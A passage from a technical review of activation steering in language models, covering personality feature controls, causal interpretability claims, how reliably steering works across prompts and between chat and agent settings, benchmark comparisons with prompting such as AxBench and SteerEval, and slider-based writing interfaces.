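All five features changed the score in the direction of their labels at both ends, and at least 94% of the answers were valid. The labels are accurate in that sense, but a control with an accurate label can still be weak. The openness feature changed the score by less than 3 percentage points from one end to the other, while the prompts changed it by 21.

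Zhang and colleagues consider their features more stable than directions from Panickssery and colleagues' method. That holds for three traits. The directions for extraversion and conscientiousness lowered the score at both settings, and the one for neuroticism left only 14% of answers valid at the high end. But for agreeableness and openness, the directions raised and lowered the score more than the features did, though only slightly more when raising agreeableness, and nearly all the answers were still valid.

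A label based on single tokens can be misleading. About 86% of the conscientiousness feature's strongest activations in the conscientious sentences fell on full stops, so someone who looked only at those tokens might have labelled it "end of sentence". Zhang and colleagues suggest that features that activate at sentence boundaries reflect the meaning of the whole sentence.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the steered model on social skills. Turning up extraversion raised its score for expressive skill from 0.45 to 0.52 and lowered its scores for managing details (0.50 to 0.41) and pursuing goals (0.39 to 0.29). These trade-offs resemble findings about extraverted people, and they take them as a sign that the model has an integrated representation of each trait. They call this "functional faithfulness".

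The evidence for it is thin. The tables show only a selection of skills, and some scores probably come from very few questions, since all those for organisational skill are multiples of one eleventh. Turning up neuroticism raised social warmth from 0.50 to 0.56, which doesn't fit neatly. The model could also have learned these combinations from text in which lively characters are careless, much as Hahm and colleagues' model learned to link owls with acacias. A user who turns up "extraversion" to get livelier answers has no warning that attention to detail may suffer.

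### What a working control proves

A control that works is only partial evidence that the model itself "represents" extraversion or honesty. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using the distinction between association and intervention from research on causality. If a classifier can predict refusals from activations, the two are associated. If adding a direction makes the model refuse more often, the intervention has an effect on the prompts tested. Neither result establishes that the model uses this direction when it refuses without steering.

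In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half the claims used wording that readers could take to mean more than the evidence supported. Labels for sparse autoencoder features have the same problem. A description that predicts when a feature is active establishes only an association, and Joshi and colleagues note that automatic scores for such descriptions can be high even for random structure.

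A direction can work without being the model's own variable for the concept, for several reasons. It may mix the concept with something else. If every cheerful example is about a holiday, the examples can't separate cheerfulness from holidays. It may rely on a shortcut, as with the business letters. It may also be one of many directions that work equally well. Under the approximation from the discussion of side effects, a push $v$ changes a property by $t \cdot v$, where $t$ lists the property's sensitivity to each number. If $t$ is (1, 1), pushes of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all change the property by 2, so measuring the text can't identify which of them, if any, the model normally uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reaches the same conclusion from its experiments, but reports that the steering vectors it tested still reliably shifted behaviour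 in the intended direction.

Joshi and colleagues say the evidence that a direction represents a concept is better if the direction keeps working on kinds of text unlike those used to find it, has a specific effect, and combines with the model's other computations as a representation of that concept should. To test a direction for formality, a researcher could measure the activity along it while the model answers a formal prompt, then set it to the same level while the model answers an informal one. If the model itself uses the direction to represent formality, the second answer should become about as formal as the first. The researcher could also remove the direction during the formal prompt and see whether the answer turns casual. If the answer stays formal, the model may still use the direction but have another way to produce the same result.

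According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues object on practical grounds that a control's internal meaning hardly matters if the control does well on carefully chosen tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on those tasks supports a prediction about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would fail on the other tasks. That seems right, but it means the need for the stronger claim about internal meaning depends on what the user intends to do. They suggest that steering may need only the right region of activation space for a group of related concepts, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating it.

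A writer who reads every draft needs a control with an accurate name and predictable settings. If a wedding speech opens like a business letter, the writer will notice and move the slider back. A company that relies on an "honesty" control in an automated system has no such check, and the system will receive kinds of requests that nobody has tested. The controls that Goyal and Daumé studied worked well on ordinary requests but weakened the models' safety when harmful requests were disguised. Anyone who uses a direction as a detector also needs the stronger claim that the direction tracks the property inside the model. Pushing along an "honesty" direction may make answers more honest even if the model's own dishonesty doesn't show up along that direction, in which case the detector would miss it.

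## Whether a control works the same across prompts, tasks and models

A control's label can accurately describe its average effect even if the control fails or does the opposite on some prompts. Suppose a formality slider is tested on ten prompts. It raises a formality score by 3 points on six of them, has no effect on one and lowers the score by 1 point on the other three. The average gain is 1.5 points, but a writer working on one of those three prompts would get less formal text.

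The share of backfiring prompts measures this failure. If $m_s(x)$ is the target property on prompt $x$ at a positive setting $s$, then

$$\text{backfiring share} = \text{fraction of test prompts with } m_s(x) - m_0(x) < 0$$

In the example, the control lowers the score on 30% of prompts. This share counts a drop of 0.01 points the same as a drop of 3 points. A direction unrelated to formality would probably lower the score on about half the prompts, so a share of 50% suggests that the control does nothing useful, not that it works backwards.

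### Where the averages came apart

Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the same steering control can have opposite effects on different questions. They calculated the steerability score, the slope of the response curve, separately for each question and called a question "anti-steerable" if its slope was negative. In several of their 40 sets of two-option questions, almost half were anti-steerable. For behaviours that steered well, such as corrigibility, the slopes clustered around one positive value, but for those that steered badly, they often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero.

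Two clusters suggest that some feature of the question determines whether steering works, and Tan and colleagues found that the letter of the target answer was one such feature. Steering toward corrigibility worked better when the corrigible answer was "B". On questions about whether the model knows what it is, steering worked better when the target answer was "A". This bias remained even though the examples used to compute each direction had both letters equally often. Correcting for the model's general preference for a letter wouldn't remove it either, because the correction changes the score before steering, not how far steering moves it. In some question sets, the letters and the words "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation in steering's effect between questions, but in others most of it remained unexplained. A formality slider for correspondence has no answer options, but other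 features of a prompt could similarly affect how well it works.

In one experiment, researchers computed steering directions on plain questions, then applied them after adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer on plain questions mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in a Llama 2 model and 0.69 in a Qwen 1.5 model, though the average effect was smaller. Directions carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback for designers because people usually want a control for something the model doesn't already do.

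Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77). Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. But both models answered the same questions, so badly written questions could also produce this correlation. A designer who fails to build a control for one model should probably check the examples before trying another model.

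### Aligned and scattered differences

Braun asked why some behaviours steer more reliably than others. He used the same Llama 2 model and 36 of the same question sets, computed each direction from 250 pairs of examples, and tested it on 500 other questions. At a coefficient of 1, steering lowered the target answer's score relative to the other answer's on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

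One predictor of reliability was how well the examples agreed. A difference-of-means direction is the average of the differences within the pairs, and those differences can point the same way or partly cancel. In this invented example, all six differences have the same length, 2.24:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Average | Length of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0.33) | 2.03 |
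| Scattered | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.75 |

In the aligned set, the cosines between the differences and their average are 0.96, 0.81 and 0.96, so adding the average moves every example in roughly the right direction. In the scattered set, the cosines are 1, 0.6 and −0.6. If the third example needs a step along (−2, 1) to show the behaviour, adding the average moves it partly in the wrong direction.

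Braun measured agreement as the average of these cosines. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which makes the steering direction shorter. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering direction for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences have equal length, that ratio is one divided by the average cosine. The average cosine would then be about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least steerable, compared with 1 for perfect alignment.

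A designer can check for scatter without generating text by recomputing the steering direction from small random subsets of the examples. For most behaviours, the direction from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the direction from 500 pairs. Behaviours whose directions needed more examples to stabilise generally steered less reliably.

The other predictor was the discriminability index, which measures how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering direction. Adding the full difference of means moves the average negative example onto the average positive one. When the groups overlap along that direction, the same step carries some examples well past the positive average and leaves others short of it. Agreement and separation were correlated across behaviours, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

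The groups have to separate along the direction used for steering. Braun also trained linear classifiers that separated the groups almost completely, even for behaviours that steered badly. This separation is weak evidence of a clean internal distinction because he measured it on the training examples. A linear boundary can nearly always divide 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each into two groups, even with random labels.

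His results are correlations, and one of his experiments counts against treating agreement as a cause. He wrote the example prompts in seven ways, some with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. The instructions made the differences agree much more closely, yet no version was consistently better, and between 29% and 43% of test questions still backfired. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the new prompts because all the test questions kept the original format. The extra agreement may have come from the instruction itself, which pushes every pair the same way. A low agreement score is therefore a useful warning when a designer compares behaviours using the same kind of examples, but rewriting the examples to raise the score may achieve nothing.

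The seven directions for one behaviour could be very different, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. They tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, but much less on the same questions. For some pairs, one direction tended to work better on the questions where the other worked worse. A designer who recomputes a direction therefore can't reuse the list of prompts that were difficult for the old one.

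### Why separation failed as a predictor elsewhere

Bas and Novak found that separation did not predict success across the 50 behaviours they studied. They measured separation as a raw distance, but that may not fully explain the result, because raw distance would probably have predicted reliability in Braun's data. There, scattered differences cancelled out and left a short steering direction, whose length is the raw distance between the two averages.

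The larger difference is in how the studies measured success. Braun measured how far steering moved each answer from its unsteered score. Bas and Novak used the average trait score of the steered text, without subtracting the unsteered score. If a model is already conscientious, a direction that has no effect on conscientiousness could still get a high score. Their average also hides prompts on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

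Bas and Novak's examples came from prompts that called for the behaviour or its opposite, much like the instructions that produced high agreement in Braun's experiment. If nearly all 50 behaviours had well-aligned examples, alignment and separation would have varied too little to be useful predictors. Bas and Novak don't report agreement, so this is a guess, but it would make the two results compatible. The evidence for using Braun's predictors is good for two-option questions in one older model. For free text, a designer would have to measure directly the share of prompts on which steering backfires.

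### Moving a control from chat to an agent

Designers usually calibrate a control on single questions in a chat, but the model may later work as an agent that calls tools over several turns. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) tested whether a coefficient chosen in chat has the same effect in an agent. Researchers often compare the two settings by dividing the effect in the agent by the effect in chat at the same coefficient. A ratio of 0.5 can arise in two ways, so it doesn't necessarily mean that steering is half as strong in the agent.

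Potency is about how large a setting is needed, so a more potent control reaches the same effect at a lower setting. Efficacy is about how large the effect can become at any setting. The invented figures below compare a chat with two agents, one with lower potency and one with lower efficacy:

| Coefficient | Effect in chat | Effect in agent with lower potency | Effect in agent with lower efficacy |
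|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 36 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

At a coefficient of 4, both agents have a ratio of 0.5. For the agent with lower potency, the designer can restore the chat effect by tripling the coefficient, since the agent reaches 0.40 at 12 and 0.60 at 36, where the chat reaches them at 4 and 12. For the agent with lower efficacy, the effect approaches a maximum of 0.40, so no coefficient will match the 0.60 that the chat reaches at 12. The designer can tell the two cases apart only by measuring the effect at several coefficients.

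Pinto steered six models to refuse more requests or fewer, using directions computed in chat. The task instructions were the same in both contexts, with up to 200 requests in each. The agent prompts added tools and a required format, which made them three to five times as long. For each context, Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and took its midpoint, the coefficient that gives half the effect, as the measure of potency. Six combinations of model and target passed the checks on data quality:

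| Model and target | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Agent divided by chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, more refusals | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 3 12B, more refusals | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, more refusals | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fewer refusals | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 2 7B, fewer refusals | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, more refusals | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |

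Llama needed a larger coefficient in the agent, while Gemma, Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo needed smaller ones. The small Qwen model showed no clear change. The shift in Llama is the least certain, because its confidence interval included zero when Pinto excluded settings above a limit meant to mark where the readings become unreliable.

The ratio of effects was confusing for the same data. In all five combinations where Pinto computed it (every row except Gemma), it was above 1 at some coefficients and below 1 at others. For Llama it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. The ratio was 1.00 for Llama at a coefficient of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen 2.5 7B, when steered to refuse more, at a coefficient of 53, although their midpoints had moved in opposite directions. At high coefficients, the effect can be close to its maximum in both contexts, which hides the difference in potency.

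The results for efficacy are less informative. The fitted maximum effects in the chat and agent settings differed by at most 0.013, but Pinto declines to conclude that efficacy was equal. When the aim is to reduce refusals, both curves end near zero refusals regardless of how many there were at the start.

Incoherent text can also create a false shift between chat and agent use. When Pinto steered OLMo to refuse more, the effect in the agent was 0.995 at a coefficient of 30 but about zero at 43, where the text had become incoherent. The fitted midpoint was 20 units higher in the agent than in chat, although the measured curve crossed the halfway mark about 4 units lower there. Pinto excluded this case. Checking coherence at each coefficient before fitting the curves would help catch such cases.

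The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agent format, because only the chat prompt included an instruction to comply, which could itself change how much steering it takes to produce a refusal. An automated AI system ran the experiments, while Pinto, the sole author, set the direction and reviewed the results. The case against relying on one ratio rests on the shape of the curves, not on these details. The size of each shift does depend on them and needs replication by someone else, preferably with a behaviour other than refusal.

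### Checking each prompt and adjusting to context

Designers should report the share of prompts on which a control backfires beside its average effect, and break the results down by features such as topic, length and format. Measuring this share in free text takes many samples per prompt. Suppose a slider raises formality by 0.10 on every prompt, but the scores of texts from the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.15. Comparing one steered text with one unsteered text would show an apparent drop on about a third of the prompts, even though the slider backfires on none of them. With 20 texts at each setting, this false share falls to about 2%. The third of prompts that backfired in Braun's results is not noise of this kind, because he calculated his scores directly from the model's output and didn't sample any text.

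The coefficient also needs to fit the context. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a slider for more refusals set to half effect could use a coefficient of 33 in chat and 20.6 in the agent. The user would see the same slider position in both, and the software would look up the coefficient. If the designer used 33 in the agent too, the steering would be 1.6 times as strong as needed, with more risk of side effects and broken text.

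Norm-scaled steering, which makes the push proportional to the activation's length, would not replace this calibration. In the five combinations where Pinto measured activations, they were 9 to 14% shorter in the agent than in chat. Scaling the push to match would close part of the gap for Qwen 2.5 7B, but for Llama it would widen the gap between the midpoints from 21% to about 36%.

Before testing Gemma, Pinto registered a forecast that the model would need a larger coefficient in the agent, but it needed a smaller one. Predicting the right coefficient would take less work than measuring it, but Pinto recommends measuring the whole curve in the context where the control will be used.

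The software can also apply steering only when specified conditions are met. In the formality example at the start, switching the slider off on the three prompts where it backfires would raise the average gain from 1.5 to 1.8 points. The software would have to recognise such prompts beforehand. This is possible if they share a feature such as a format, but much of the variation that Tan and colleagues found had no known cause. The best measured benefit of conditional steering is the reduction in side effects that Siu and colleagues found on targets such as refusal. With a formality slider, the software could at least warn the writer when the control is unlikely to work on the current prompt.

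Adding conditions or adjusting the strength still pushes every prompt along the same line. If the examples for a behaviour are scattered, some prompts may need a different direction, and Braun suggests more flexible methods for such behaviours. One option is K-Steering, which computes a new push for each activation but needs much more compute. DimSteer computes new directions for each prompt, so they don't have to work on any other.

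## How controls are tested and compared with written instructions

Measuring a control's effect on each prompt shows how much the text changes, but designers also need a baseline. If a formality slider raises the formality score by 0.3, any other intervention of the same strength might have raised it as much, and the instruction "write formally" might have raised it more. A good test compares the slider with both alternatives, on prompts that were not used to build it.

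### Setting up the test

The evaluator starts by writing down the target property and the properties that should stay the same. Someone who chooses them after seeing the results can nearly always find a property that changed as desired and overlook an unwanted change in another. Goyal and Daumé ask for benchmarks that list both kinds of property, and the goal-space measure of Chang and colleagues is one way to score them together.

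Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steered two models to be less sycophantic. A model that stops agreeing with its users might also start to contradict true statements, so they gave a steered Qwen model eight true claims and eight false ones, such as "water is a chemical element". With steering directions for the roles of Skeptic and Judge, the model gave the right fact in all 16 cases, as it did without steering. This result rules out only a large side effect, because a control that made one answer in ten wrong would still pass a test of 16 claims nearly one time in five.

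The evaluator needs two sets of prompts, one for choosing the layer and coefficient and another for measuring the final result. Suppose 14 settings of a control all have a true score of 0.50, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the 14 measured scores will be about 0.67 on average. An evaluator who reports that score will claim a gain of 0.17 that doesn't exist, because the same setting would average 0.50 on new prompts.

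Kelkar and colleagues split their questions in half, chose each coefficient on one half and tested it on the other. They repeated this with several random splits and used the coefficient that performed best most often. As a result, 18 to 22 of the 150 questions in each final test had also helped to choose the coefficient in another split. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) is stricter in that it keeps one setting for every scenario, including its stress tests, because a control in a finished product has to work without retuning for each new situation.

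Tests should cover both positive and negative settings. Negative settings show whether a direction has the wrong sign. They also show whether a control lowers the target score whichever way the user moves it, which would suggest damage rather than steering. Kelkar and colleagues tried four positive and four negative coefficients. Sycophancy fell in Gemma when they steered toward either of two further roles, Scientist and Contrarian, and in Qwen when they steered away from either role. Testing only positive settings would have missed the effect in Qwen.

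### Random directions as a baseline

The evaluator should also steer with random directions of the same length, at the same layer and coefficient, because steering can appear to reduce sycophancy just by disrupting the model. On questions with two options, the unsteered Qwen model took the user's side 84% of the time. A model disrupted enough to answer at random would do so about half the time, which would look like a large improvement.

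The test used 300 philosophical questions. Each one states the user's opinion and offers two answers, one of which agrees with it. The model saw every question with the answers in both orders, because Gemma had a 93% bias toward option A. The score is the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other. Kelkar and colleagues compared three "critical" roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) with ten random directions:

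| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score, random directions | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| Standard deviation among random directions | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Critical roles, standard deviations beyond the random average | 2.5 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.7 |

In Gemma, random directions barely changed sycophancy, so the roles' effect comes from their particular directions. In Qwen, judging by the figures, the roles changed the score by about −1.7 to −2.3, so the average random direction produced between a third and a half of that effect.

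This weakens one of the study's main results, that the role directions worked almost as well as a direction built for sycophancy with Panickssery and colleagues' method. The role directions had 68% of that direction's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen, but in Qwen the effects of both probably include a good deal of general disturbance. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not test whether the role directions beat the random ones by more than chance, and ten random directions give only a rough idea of how much random effects vary.

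A random direction can be meaningfully compared with the role directions only if both use the same coefficient. At ten times the coefficient used for the roles, a random direction made Qwen produce only repetitive text.

### Prompts, judges and spread

Because writing a prompt takes less work than building a control, the evaluator should compare the control with a carefully written prompt. If the control is a slider, the comparison should use several prompts that ask for different degrees of the behavior, like the graded prompts in Kirk and colleagues' study of relationships. The evaluator should then test the control and the prompt together, because people who use a slider will still write instructions, and the control has to add something to what those instructions achieve.

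Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, combined a trained steering direction with written instructions about format, such as avoiding commas, in four models with up to 9 billion parameters. This raised the share of responses that obeyed the instruction by 7 to 24 percentage points over the instruction alone, but coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points on a 100-point scale. The gains agree with what Braun and colleagues found when they combined steering and prompting in summaries.

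An informal experiment from early 2025 found a similar trade-off with a tool from Goodfire, an interpretability company. The tool takes a request such as "be funny" and picks sparse autoencoder features to match. In two Llama models, the tool alone lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale and changed behaviour less than a plain instruction did. Combining the tool with the instruction changed behaviour the most, but coherence still fell. The experiment tested only ten goals with 30 prompts each, and Goodfire has since updated its software, so the results are weak evidence about current tools.

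Because a language model usually does the scoring, people should rate a sample of the same texts without knowing which method produced them. Equal strictness towards every method doesn't affect their ranking, but a bias towards one style of text can. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings with those of Danish students in a small trial. The students were more generous on some scores, but there was no clear sign that the model favoured any steering method. Jørgensen and Hansen also found on-topic responses that the model had given no credit for topic. Ratings of finished texts can't replace measures taken from users, who may find a control awkward even if its output is good.

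Evaluators should report the spread of scores as well as the average. *MAxBench* (2026), which tests how well methods recover a concept with many possible values, gives prompting a concept score of 0.67 ± 0.34 and a fluency score of 2.00 ± 0.01, both out of 2. The prompted text was reliably fluent, but how well it expressed the concept varied widely.

Variation in scores between concepts can also hide a real difference between two methods. Suppose one method scores 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4 on three concepts and another scores 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5. The averages, 0.8 and 0.9, are close compared with the variation between concepts, but the second method scores 0.1 higher on every concept. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) therefore compares its methods concept by concept.

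### AxBench

AxBench is the best-known comparison of steering with prompting. Wu and colleagues built it because earlier benchmarks covered only a few methods on small tasks. They used two layers in each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and sampled 500 concepts for each layer from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features.

For each concept, the model answers ten instructions from a general collection, in up to 128 tokens, at 14 steering strengths. Five of the instructions serve to choose the strength and the other five to score it. A language model judge gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for its relation to the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

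$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any of the three ratings is 0, the score is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and three ratings of 1 give 1. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, which the software placed before the request. The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (a trained change to the activations) | 0.741 |
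| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 |
| LoRA (a small trained add-on to the weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Prompting ranked first, followed by the fine-tuning methods, among which Wu and colleagues include LoReFT. Full fine-tuning required too much compute to run in every setting, so its result covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts. Wu and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

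No response can score between 0 and 1, so an average of 0.239 for steering with a difference of means reflects frequent failures rather than a weak but steady effect. At least 76% of those responses scored zero because they lacked the concept, ignored the instruction or were not fluent. For prompting, between 11% and 55% of responses must have scored zero.

Prompting outscored ReFT-r1 by more in the larger model. At layer 10 of the 2B model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and prompting scored 0.698. In the 9B model, prompting scored about 1.07, and ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 at one layer and 0.401 at the other. Prompting relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, which tends to improve with size. The gap might therefore be even wider in today's largest models, but two sizes from one model family are weak evidence for a trend.

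### How the gap stands now

Some later methods have outperformed the AxBench prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte developed theirs by studying how a prompt changes a model's activations. They took a response that the model had written under an instruction, such as one to flatter the user, and ran it through the model again without the instruction. The difference between the two sets of activations shows how much the instruction affected each token. The instruction strongly affected some tokens and barely affected others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength to every token.

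Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), therefore computes a separate strength for each token:

$$h' = h + \alpha \cdot \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\, v$$

Here $v$ is the steering direction, $\alpha$ is still the number that a user could set, and training fits $v$, the list $w$ and the constant $b$. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 2 for one token and −1 for the next, the first gets a push of $2\alpha v$ and the second gets none. In the strongest version, the software does this at every layer, and training makes the resulting activations as close as possible to those under the prompt. The AxBench scores at layer 20 were:

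| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Best trained direction at one layer | 0.618 | 0.903 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PSR at every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

HyperSteer uses a second network that takes the request and a description of the concept as input and computes what change to make.

The simple slider used in most of this research, with one direction at one layer, still scores lower than a prompt. The methods that beat the prompt are more complicated, and their lead on the larger model is small. The prompt scores 1.075 in the original results and 1.054 in Heyman and Vandeputte's breakdown, so a lead of 0.045 could shrink or grow with a new set of responses. The comparison also used one fixed wording for the prompt but the best of several strengths for the activation methods.

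PSR beat prompting by bringing in the concept more often, but its responses were less relevant to the request. In the 2B model, PSR scored 1.06 for the concept and 1.43 for relevance, while prompting scored 0.72 and 1.76. The relevance scores were closer in the 9B model, at 1.74 for PSR and 1.86 for prompting. A user who cares more about getting an answer than about the concept might still prefer prompting.

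*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) shows how much preferences about fluency and relevance can matter when comparing steering methods. It tests methods on 50 AxBench concepts and requires fluency and relevance ratings to meet a minimum threshold. Once the threshold passed 1.2, the methods with the strongest effects lost the most. Very high thresholds made the comparison unreliable because it included only concepts that met the threshold with every method. The gain from steering along a principal component appeared to rise from 96% to 119% as the threshold increased, but only because the concepts it handled badly had been excluded.

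Later work has also reported better results for sparse autoencoders. Arad and colleagues raised the scores by filtering out features that have little effect on the generated text. Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They looked for features whose activity predicted the tags that people had put on forum posts, such as "baseball", and tuned the strength of each feature separately. On tags from several forums, these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline.

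Prompting still scored higher than feature steering. It also improved with the new labels, perhaps because a label like "baseball" is easier to act on than a typical feature description. The original scores therefore partly reflect bad labels. But like Arad and colleagues' filter, the new method leaves out concepts that have no good feature. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

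### Whether AxBench rewards the wrong thing

Goyal and Daumé object that AxBench requires a model to include a concept even if the result "is not related to the question or does not make sense". A response about boiling eggs can get the full concept score by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. That mention would be a fault in ordinary use, and a benchmark that rewards it provides no clear way to determine what a control should leave unchanged.

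The scoring rule partly addresses this, because a response that drops the eggs and talks only about the bridge gets a zero for the instruction and therefore a zero overall. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which uses the same concepts, presents the mismatch as a demand on the method, which has to produce a response that shows the concept and still answers an unrelated request. The mismatch does make the test harder to pass by accident, because an unsteered model would rarely mention the bridge in a recipe.

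The objection holds for specificity, though. AxBench would not penalize a formality control that doubled the length of every text or made the model more flattering, as long as the text stayed fluent and relevant. It therefore provides good evidence about how strongly a method can introduce a topic before the text suffers, but almost none about disentanglement. Goyal and Daumé found the same gap elsewhere. Of the 12 benchmarks and steering methods they reviewed, only two had checked behaviours close to the target, and none had checked whether those behaviours held up on unusual inputs.

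AxBench may also be a poor guide to how well a method controls style, because many of its concepts are topics or particular kinds of word. Someone who moves a formality slider wants the same content in a different style. A method could be good at making recipes formal even if it is bad at inserting an unrelated topic, such as bridges, into them.

### From broad intent to exact wording

SteerEval, a benchmark from Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tests targets closer to those of a slider. It covers three domains (language features, sentiment and personality) at three levels of detail. The first level sets what to express, the second how to express it, and the third the exact wording:

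| Domain | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language features | More redundancy | Immediate paraphrase | Include "(i.e.," |
| Sentiment | High enthusiasm | Celebratory emphasis | Include "hooray" |
| Personality | Autonomy | Self-directed choice | Include "self-authored" |

Each domain has eight concepts at each level. A language model wrote the questions, then rewrote them so that their phrasing would not reveal the concept. For each question, it also wrote one answer with the concept and one with its opposite, keeping the wording of the two as similar as possible. Pairs of human annotators checked the data. AxBench has no such levels or matched answers, and its test instructions are unrelated to its concepts.

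Another language model scored the responses for concept, instruction and fluency, this time from 0 to 4, again with a harmonic mean. The results for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the three domains, were:

| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Principal component | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
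| RePS (a trained steering direction) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |

These averages come from the published scores for each domain. The paper's text gives somewhat lower figures for the activation methods, such as a drop from 2.76 to 0.07 for difference of means, but the pattern is the same.

At the first level, a difference of means did as well as a prompt, whereas in AxBench it scored about a quarter as much. The type of target may not explain all of this difference, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways, including the quality of the example pairs. The result varied between models. At this level, the difference of means scored slightly below the prompt in Qwen 2.5 7B (2.69 against 2.75) and a little further below it in Llama 3.1 8B (2.68 against 2.85). Adding three worked examples to the prompt widened the prompt's lead in both models.

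At the third level, the difference of means did no better than the unsteered model. This makes sense because the method applies the same change to every token, whereas a response needs "hooray" only once and in a suitable place. RePS kept some control over wording in Gemma but scored only about 1.0 in the other two models. Prompts scored near 3 at every level in Gemma, since a model that can follow instructions can easily include a word it has just read.

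Gemma scored 1.61 out of 4 without steering on broad sentiment targets such as enthusiasm, so steering accounts for only part of its steered scores on those targets. SteerEval suggests that a well-made steering direction can compete with a written instruction for a target such as formality or warmth. Prompting is the better choice when the text needs to contain a particular phrase.

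## Controls in the hands of users

A judge model can rate thousands of steered texts, but its ratings don't show whether a person could have used the controls to produce the text they had in mind. Testing that requires users, a working interface and a writing task. Only a few research groups have run such studies, and most of this section draws on three systems that work in different ways.

DimSteer puts style sliders beside a draft. In *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2026), users plan dinners, gifts and trips with a chatbot whose answers can lean toward one side of a preference, such as budget or luxury. Both systems change the model's activations. Malleable Prompting, the system in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, turns phrases the user has typed, such as "funny", into sliders and other widgets, and changes next-token probabilities instead.

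### Moving a slider instead of describing a change

All three systems draw on direct manipulation, which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman described in 1983. The user acts on something visible, changes it gradually and can undo the change. A chat box offers little of this. A writer who types "a bit shorter" may get a text that is far too short, and asking for "slightly longer than that" doesn't restore the earlier draft. One participant in the Malleable Prompting study wanted to halve a text, but the chatbot cut it to a fifth of its length.

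A slider is visible, but its response curve determines whether its effect is gradual. The effect is also hard to reverse exactly, because the model may write different text when a user returns to an earlier setting. DimSteer avoids this by storing each finished draft and showing it again when the writer returns to that setting.

The second principle is recognition over recall, which DimSteer takes from Jakob Nielsen's work on usability. People find it easier to pick a suitable option from a list than to think of one themselves. With a blank prompt box, a writer has to notice that something is wrong with a draft, work out what it is and put it into words. Mallavarapu and Gu also draw on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued that people often form their preferences while looking at the options. A writer might therefore have no opinion about directness until they see a slider for it.

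An interface can allow direct manipulation without relying on recognition, or the reverse. A slider that the user has to name first allows direct manipulation but still requires recall, while a row of suggested instructions allows recognition without a slider. Malleable Prompting starts from the user's own words, although a button can add suggested preferences to a short prompt. DimSteer starts from differences among the model's drafts.

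### Range and zero point

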